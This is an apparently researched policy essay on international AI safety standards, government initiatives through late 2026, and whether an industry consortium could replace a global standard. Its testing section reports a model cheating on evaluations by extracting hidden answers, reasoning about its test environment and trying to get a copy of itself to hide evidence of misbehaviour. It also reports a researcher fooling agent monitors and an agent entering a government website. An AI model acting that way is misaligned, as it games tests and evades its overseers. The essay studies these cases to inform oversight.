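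States that join would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to that jurisdiction. The export ban partly addresses the problem of attacks from abroad, because a developer without chips would struggle to train a frontier model.

The proposal would appeal to governments that worry about secrets, because international inspectors would examine a regulator's work and might rarely need to see a company's model weights. The organisation could also stay fairly small, since there are far fewer jurisdictions than models.

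The import ban would be hard to enforce, though. A car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other, so customs officers would have to rely on the manufacturer's word. The scheme also depends on the cooperation of the countries it most needs to restrain. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and few governments would stop importing from either country because an international body had withdrawn a certificate. The scheme would probably work better against a small country that tried to attract developers with weak rules.

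### The case for one standard and the case for several

Having several standards is risky even if no country is deliberately lax. Suppose five countries each test a dangerous model, each test has a 10% chance of missing the danger, and the misses are independent. If approval in any one country is enough to let the model out, and the harm crosses borders, the chance of a release is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 41\%$$

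With one common test, the chance that an unsafe model could be released in at least one of the five countries would be 10%. If one country doesn't test at all, the chance is 100%, and a developer with a doubtful model would know to release it there.

The calculation reverses if a developer needs approval from all five countries before releasing the model anywhere. The chance that all five tests miss the danger is then $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. In practice it would be much higher, because testers in different countries read the same research and would tend to miss the same things. Requiring five approvals would also block more safe models. If each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, about 23% of safe models would fail at least one.

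Cost is another argument for a common standard, and it matters most to small developers. If 20 countries each required their own $5 million review, the total of $100 million would be 0.25% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, but 100% for one that earns $100 million. A certificate accepted everywhere would reduce the cost to $5 million for each developer. Agreeing only on the text of the standard would save less, since each country could still insist on running the test itself.

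The first argument for having several standards is that little is known about which rules work. Illinois requires annual audits, California registers auditors, and the EU has a code of practice. In a few years researchers may be able to compare the results. A single global standard would leave no one outside it to compare with, which is already a problem in judging the nuclear operators' institute.

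A single committee is also a more attractive target for capture. Companies allegedly packed some national committees to get Office Open XML approved, but they needed to win over many of them. If the world had only one standard, a company would need to win over only one committee to get a lenient threshold into it.

A shared certificate can also spread a mistake. The American regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. But each regulator could still ground the aircraft independently. China did so the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. If a single global authority had made the decision, passengers everywhere would have depended on how quickly it admitted its error.

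Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weighed similar considerations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drawing on the history of other international regimes. In their view, a central institution would have more political power and would save governments from taking part in many forums. A well-designed one could also stop countries and companies from choosing whichever forum suits them. But a central institution may be slow, and hard to change once it exists. It also has to choose between strict rules that deter countries from joining and mild rules that many will sign.

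They conclude that an institution's design matters more than whether it is centralised, and that getting locked into a bad institution could be worse than fragmentation. They argue by analogy with regimes for other subjects, which can't settle how fast an AI institution would need to act. But frontier models change every few months, which makes their worry about slowness more serious.

A common minimum that countries may exceed would raise requirements in the weakest jurisdictions while letting others experiment with stricter tests. Small developers would still face extra costs in the stricter countries, and the approach would work only if the minimum were high enough to stop a dangerous release.

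### How far governments had got by December 2026

| Step | Status | Which meaning it moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Not binding | One text, with a possible authority later |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for incidents | None yet |
| Paris call | Voluntary | One text, and some groundwork for one certificate |
| Australia's plan | Announced without a draft law | A required level, in one country |
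| UK's G20 plan | Details still to come | Probably one text, among willing countries |

#### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, as well as the president of the European Commission. By the next day the number was 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

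The statement calls for governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, which would move them towards a single standard. It also calls for companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no technical thresholds and creates no testing regime, so it doesn't require any particular level of safety.

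Its most ambitious request is that UN members explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a body of that kind within the UN, but InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he left the form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN.

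The comparison with the IAEA suggests an institution weaker than a single global authority. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and can report a state that breaks its obligations, but national regulators license reactors, and the IAEA can't shut one down. An institution that convenes states would similarly leave them to decide what to do.

In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for something narrower, an international body to oversee incident reports and standards for containing models that can carry out cyber attacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) says their letter called for advanced models to start out isolated from external networks. That is closer to a required level, because an inspector can check whether a model is connected to the internet. A few days earlier, Virkkunen, of the European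 Commission, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

#### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged to hold more talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

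A channel for reporting incidents isn't a standard in any of the four senses. The two governments would at most need to agree on what counts as an incident. The channel would still be useful, because neither government is likely to accept the other's certificate, and a warning can help even when they don't trust each other's tests.

#### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already signed the September call. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and there were four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

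ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary and the leaders of the UK and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the first signatories. BetaKit reports that China, Google and Meta were not among them either.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standardised format in a public repository. These commitments mainly move towards one text, but they also help with one certificate, since a regulator can't rely on a foreign test without knowing how the tester ran it.

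The declaration still lets each country choose how strict its required level of safety will be, because the signatories commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, similarly said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

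Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, and governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power.

In a video message to a UN summit in Barbados, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the call, and that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This condition resembles the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose, but companies would find it much easier to meet, because they would have to agree to principles rather than pass a test. At the same summit, the UN secretary-general,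 António Guterres, called on states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risk.

#### Australia's plan

On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. The government acted after an OpenAI agent got into one of its health websites. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes six duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and keep up with changes to the rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

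Of the five steps, this comes closest to a required level of safety, because it would carry legal penalties. But the government has not yet set the penalties or defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or an incident. If the law lets each developer decide which risks are serious, it will have the same gap as the Illinois law.

Australia would control access to its own market. A developer might leave a market of that size rather than change a model it sells worldwide, so the plan would have more influence on developers if larger countries adopted the same duties. Even then, it would apply only to companies that operate in those countries.

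#### The UK and the G20

The UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The National reports that the government wants to use the presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December. He has also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he wants to advance international standards.

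The institute's expertise depends on access that Britain doesn't control. The Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October. A country whose testers can lose access this way couldn't offer a reliable certificate to anyone else.

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both belong to the G20, so Burnham can at least raise the subject with them. Neither signed the September call or the Paris call at its launch. A coalition of willing countries could go ahead without them and would probably agree on stricter rules. But those rules would not bind most of the companies that build frontier models unless the coalition's members required companies to follow them to enter their markets.

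## Can a consortium take the place of a global standard?

If governments can't agree on a global standard for AI safety, the companies might write one themselves. Only a handful of developers build frontier models, and they wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. But for their rule to do the work of a global standard, five things would have to be true:

1. The consortium's members include everyone whose conduct matters.
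2. Members can specify safety and measure it.
3. They can revise the rules as fast as the models change.
4. They comply even when it costs them money.
5. Outsiders accept rules written by the firms that have to follow them.

If all five premises hold, developers everywhere would work from the same text and meet the same required level of safety, and governments could accept the same certificate. The lack of a single authority behind the text would then matter much less. But strength in one premise can't make up for failure in another, so an excellent test is little help if the developer of the most dangerous model never joined.

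### Two arguments for relying on standards

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early case for using international standards to reduce the risks of AI development. He distinguished "network" standards, which firms follow because other firms do, from "enforced" standards, which limit harm to others and need someone to check compliance. These roughly match the compatibility and safety standards described earlier.

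Cihon preferred ISO and the IEC to consortia, because the groups behind common software standards had no experience of monitoring or enforcing them worldwide. ISO and IEC standards could also spread in more ways. Governments could cite them in regulations and purchasing contracts, large companies could demand them from suppliers, and a firm that complied might pay lower insurance premiums or have a better defence in court. One large market might be enough to start this spread. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, DuPont lobbied for a global agreement so that its foreign competitors would face similar rules.

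Cihon's main example of a costly standard that spread is ISO 14001. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. That is good evidence that firms will pay for a certificate, but it doesn't show how much pollution they prevented, and Cihon says the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. He also concedes that market pressure weakens as an activity gets further from a sale, so basic research would need outside pressure. A model that a developer uses only internally would need it too.

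Cihon therefore relies most on measurement and compliance, with governments and customers pressing companies to comply. Membership and acceptance are less of a problem for him because ISO already has Chinese and American members and an established reputation, but speed is the weak point of his case today.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file that would accompany an AI system and list its purpose, training data, test results, energy use and known limits. A regulator in any country could check the same file against its own legal limits.

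Wasi and colleagues cite lists of software components, for which SPDX is one format, as a precedent. An American executive order and government purchasing rules made such lists a practical requirement without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues expect large public buyers to require risk manifests within one or two years, and cloud providers to settle on a single format within about three. ISO and the IEC might ratify that format after four or five years. This timetable is an informed guess based on analogies, such as the six years the EU's data protection law took from proposal to enforcement.

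This proposal depends on measurement, frequent revision and buyers' willingness to insist on the manifest. It can work without everyone joining, because a common file format is useful even if only some countries adopt it. A limit on dangerous capabilities would need every developer to comply, since one that ignores it can hurt people anywhere. The manifest's main measurements are also of bias, energy use and the origin of data, which mostly fall outside AI safety in the narrow sense.

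A digital signature on the manifest would show that nobody had changed the results after signing, but not that the developer had chosen a fair test, so Wasi and colleagues want independent auditors to repeat the evaluations. They present the manifest as an addition to law, and Cihon likewise expects governments to do much of the enforcing. Neither goes as far as arguing that a consortium could be a full substitute.

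### Who would have to join

The companies are few enough to reach an agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Meta took part even though it rejects common safety standards.

Chinese developers are much harder to include. In July 2026 China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. Many observers had expected that to take much longer. The American companies have released newer models since, so one launch shows only roughly how far open-weight models lag behind.

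The lag limits what a consortium can achieve by holding a model back. Suppose an open-weight developer outside the consortium is four months behind. If the members withhold a dangerous model for a year, attackers will have something similar after four months. Those four months could still be valuable if software companies used them to fix the weaknesses the model had found.

Some Chinese companies join Western industry bodies, as Huawei did with the Agentic AI Foundation. But that foundation mainly writes compatibility standards, whereas a safety consortium would have to discuss which models can break into networks. Kahn also reports that the US Treasury secretary planned to investigate whether Chinese developers were stealing American companies' technology. Under these conditions, neither side is likely to show the other its most sensitive test results.

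A consortium could test outsiders' open-weight models without the developers' permission. METR did this with DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, according to the list of evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The results can warn governments and customers, but only after a model is released. And, as Kahn points out, a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never sell it, and an industry body might not know it existed.

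### What a test can establish

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observes that people often call for standards without saying what kind they want. To decide when members must hold back a model, a consortium needs a measurement that competent testers can repeat with roughly the same result.

METR's "time horizon" is one of the best-known measurements of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In January, one of the measure's main authors warned that people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

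The problem became much worse in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The test result depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
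|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a consortium had agreed to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under the limit by METR's usual method and over it by the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Long time horizons are hard to measure partly because there are few long tasks. METR's current set has 228 tasks, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more (METR 2026). The Decoder reports that only five would take 16 hours or more.

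METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and from test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgement that relies partly on the developer's own figures. A rule that costs a company billions of dollars would need firmer evidence, because the company would dispute it.

A time horizon doesn't measure whether a model can help with a biological attack, and more specific tests may be more reliable. But any test is harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was running in. In its own incident reports, OpenAI described the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

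METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A standard that limits observed misbehaviour could therefore reward the developer whose model hides it best. METR says that testing before release can't rule out hidden misbehaviour without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

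A consortium could instead standardise things that are easier to check. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than one model's score on one day, and labelling early results as provisional. For example, a rule could require each developer to monitor its agents and let outsiders try to evade the monitors. METR (2026) describes such an exercise, in which a researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A developer can act on such a finding, and a tester can then repeat the exercise.

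However, good monitoring would mainly help with agents that exceed their permissions inside the company, and it doesn't settle whether a model is too dangerous to release. A consortium that required regular outside testing also might not find enough testers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

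### Whether the rules can keep up

METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-4o on 7 August 2024. If ISO had approved a project on a testing standard that day, the committee could still be drafting it now, because the usual 36-month limit would run until August 2027. METR has since published seven more reports that cover OpenAI models. By November 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

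Progress may also be speeding up. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate is right, a committee that takes six months to revise a test now falls as far behind as one that took twelve months did a year earlier.

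Even scientists who only have to describe AI have had trouble keeping up with it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report needed an update in the same year as the original. The members of a consortium must both describe the latest models and agree on what to do about them.

Wasi and colleagues suggest dividing a standard into modules. A stable core might specify who must test a model and who must see the results, while a separate module lists the current tests. Members could then replace the tests every few months without revising the rest of the standard. Wasi and colleagues accept that updating too often would wear companies out and force certifiers to keep repeating their work.

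A consortium probably does best on this premise, though commercial stakes slowed the IETF and would probably slow a safety consortium too.

A consortium's speed also makes its rules easier to weaken. If members can change a test within a month, they can loosen it shortly before it is applied to a model they expect to fail. A consortium could guard against this by letting stricter tests take effect at once and requiring several months' public notice for looser ones.

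### Who could make members comply

A costly safety rule probably needs a gatekeeper to enforce it, as browser makers do for website certificates. Four kinds of organisation might do this for AI.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could detect | What it could withhold | What it could lose by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Large training runs and heavy use on its own computers | Computing power | A very large customer |
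| Chip maker | Large orders | Future chips and technical support | Sales |
| Insurer | Missing tests or audits, if it asks for them | Cover against claims | Premiums |
| Large customer | A missing certificate | A contract | Use of a model that its competitors may have |

A cloud provider is the closest equivalent to a browser maker. It controls something most developers need, and when computing power is scarce, it can rent the same machines to someone else if it turns a developer away. But it can't tell from the amount of computing a developer uses whether the developer ran an agreed safety test, so its contract would have to require evidence from an independent tester.

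The larger problem is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft both provide cloud services and develop AI models. If one of them cut off a rival for breaking a safety rule, the rival could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. And no outside cloud provider could easily cut off Google, which has its own data centres.

Chip makers have less control over a model that already exists, because the chips they have delivered will keep working. They could threaten to refuse a developer's next order, which would matter if the developer were planning a larger model. Google designs its own AI chips, so this threat would affect it less than its competitors. Nvidia's chief executive opposed the idea of a standards body, so Nvidia is unlikely to volunteer to enforce the body's rules.

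An insurer cares about harm to third parties only to the extent that it has to pay for it. If an attack does $10 billion of damage and the developer's policy covers $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to demand precautions against the other $9.5 billion. Unlike American nuclear operators, AI developers don't have to share the cost of each other's accidents, and they are unlikely to volunteer to.

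Among customers, governments have the best reason to consider outsiders. Cihon notes that the US Department of Defense already writes international standards into software contracts and uses them to judge compliance. A safety certificate could work the same way. This would become difficult if a defence agency wanted the most capable model available and that model had no certificate.

Government purchasing and cloud contracts could each make a consortium's rule harder to ignore, but neither yet looks as reliable as browser makers' control of certificates.

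### Whether outsiders would accept the rules

Countries sometimes rely on a foreign body's judgement. Kahn points out that many drug regulators follow the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, and he thinks a sufficiently strict American AI body could similarly become the world's standard-setter. But the FDA is a public agency, and the companies whose drugs it approves have no vote in its decisions.

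Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body that American industry pays for. Outsiders would also have to trust evidence they can't see. Evaluators now usually get access to unreleased models at the company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

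METR's later study of Anthropic had a similar problem. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk "were redacted". Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that Anthropic also revised the substance of the text, but the words Zvi quotes support only the claim about redaction. Even so, the redactions prevent readers from checking the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

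A consortium could earn more trust by giving up some control. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, in addition to keeping industry money out of the specifications. They would also cover funding and access to models, including internal ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

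These changes would help, but they would also give companies less reason to join. A body with public money, government seats and guaranteed access to its members' secrets would be quite different from a typical consortium. Companies would probably accept these terms only if they expected a government to require something stricter otherwise.

### When four developers wait and the fifth releases

Suppose five leading developers have each built a similar model. A consortium tests the models and finds that all five can help an attacker break into hospital networks. The consortium's rule requires members to delay release for three months while they add safeguards. Four developers wait, but the fifth releases its model without waiting.

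Each model would normally earn $500 million a month. Over the three months, the fifth developer earns $1.5 billion from its own customers. It also attracts a quarter of the business that the other four have given up, worth another $1.5 billion. Breaking the rule therefore earns it $3 billion.

#### With no backing

The consortium can expel the fifth developer, which would lose access to shared information and perhaps the right to use a logo. These benefits are unlikely to be worth $3 billion. The other four lose customers every week, which gives them a growing reason to release too.

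The delay protects people better from accidents than from attacks. An attacker needs only one capable model, so four delays do little good if the fifth model is easy to obtain. Accidents with agents that exceed their permissions depend more on how many people use the models. If use is proportional to revenue, total use would be 40% of what it would have been after five releases, and such accidents might fall by 60%. That benefit would last at least until one of the four cautious developers ended its delay.

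#### With a gatekeeper

Now suppose the fifth developer rents its computers from a cloud provider that has promised to cut off anyone who breaks the rule, and that losing the contract would cost the developer $6 billion. A developer that considers only its own profits will wait if

$$p \times 6 > 3, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.5$$

where $p$ is the chance that the provider really does cut it off. Everyone can see a public release, so $p$ depends mainly on the provider's nerve. The provider might hesitate to lose a major customer, or might own a share of the developer. If a second provider offered replacement machines and reduced the loss to $2 billion, even a certain cut-off wouldn't be enough.

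The threat also has to work in advance. If the fifth developer publishes its model's weights, cutting it off afterwards won't remove the copies from other people's computers. And an American cloud provider has no leverage over a Chinese developer that uses machines in China.

#### With a law

A law could make every developer wait, including those that never joined the consortium. It would also remove much of the antitrust risk for the other four.

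A fine alone might not be enough. The Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation is 0.1% of what the fifth developer gains. If its annual turnover were $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, a fifth of the gain.

A law that made the test a condition of sale would be much stronger. If the United States accounted for 60% of the developer's expected gain, a ban there would reduce that gain from $3 billion to $1.2 billion, and the developer could still profit by releasing the model elsewhere. An export-control order, like the one that froze Anthropic's models, could prevent an American company from doing so, but a foreign company could still gain the $1.2 billion. The law would therefore work best if other large markets had the same requirement.

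### Substitute, forerunner or technical arm

A consortium can be useful without replacing a global standard. It could write a first version of the standard for others to adopt, or do technical work for a public regulator.

| Role | What the consortium does | What others provide | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Writes the rule, tests models and punishes members | Nothing essential | One important developer stays out or leaves |
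| Forerunner | Writes a rule and tries it out | ISO and the IEC provide wider agreement, or a legislature makes the rule compulsory | Members' early choices become hard to change |
| Technical arm | Develops tests and tools | A regulator sets the limits and enforces them | The regulator depends on the companies' knowledge |

A consortium can take the place of a global standard only if all five premises hold, and the case of the fifth developer shows how easily the failure of one could undo the rule. The premises about membership and compliance are the weakest. Better measurement wouldn't fix either, though it would make a broken promise easier to prove.

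A consortium writing a forerunner to a global standard mainly needs to make it measurable and finish it quickly. *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance* (Cihon, 2019) recommended that some standards begin outside the formal bodies and then move to ISO or the IEC under existing procedures. It called standards a "first step". A later treaty could also build on them, just as the international treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards.

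The consortium could try its tests on real models while the slower standards bodies caught up. If a test rewarded concealment, members could replace it before it became law. But the tests would be voluntary until then. The Franklin Institute's boiler standards took 16 years to become legal regulations, and developers would release many generations of AI models during a similar wait.

When Hassabis proposed his standards body, Bengio asked for a clear and precise route from voluntary to mandatory rules, Kahn reports. A consortium could commit to part of that route by setting a date for handing its text to a regulator or to ISO. Companies can help with the rest by supporting legislation. Amodei has since published a second essay setting out five things an AI law should include, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

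If a consortium served as a regulator's technical arm, the regulator could deal with developers that refused to join or comply. Nguyen and colleagues would leave the evaluations to institutions with a record of public service and have companies help build the testing tools. The companies' expertise would improve the measurements, but the companies would not decide how much risk other people must accept.

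Like the arrangement between the American nuclear operators' institute and the nuclear regulator, this one depends on a capable public agency. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is an obvious candidate in the United States, but Kahn reports that its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. A regulator without stable leadership or enough testers could end up approving whatever the companies gave it.

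A regulator also has no power outside its own market. Several regulators could still adopt the same written tests without a common authority, and each could set its own limit. Regulators in Europe or China would probably want their own testers to reproduce the results before relying on them.
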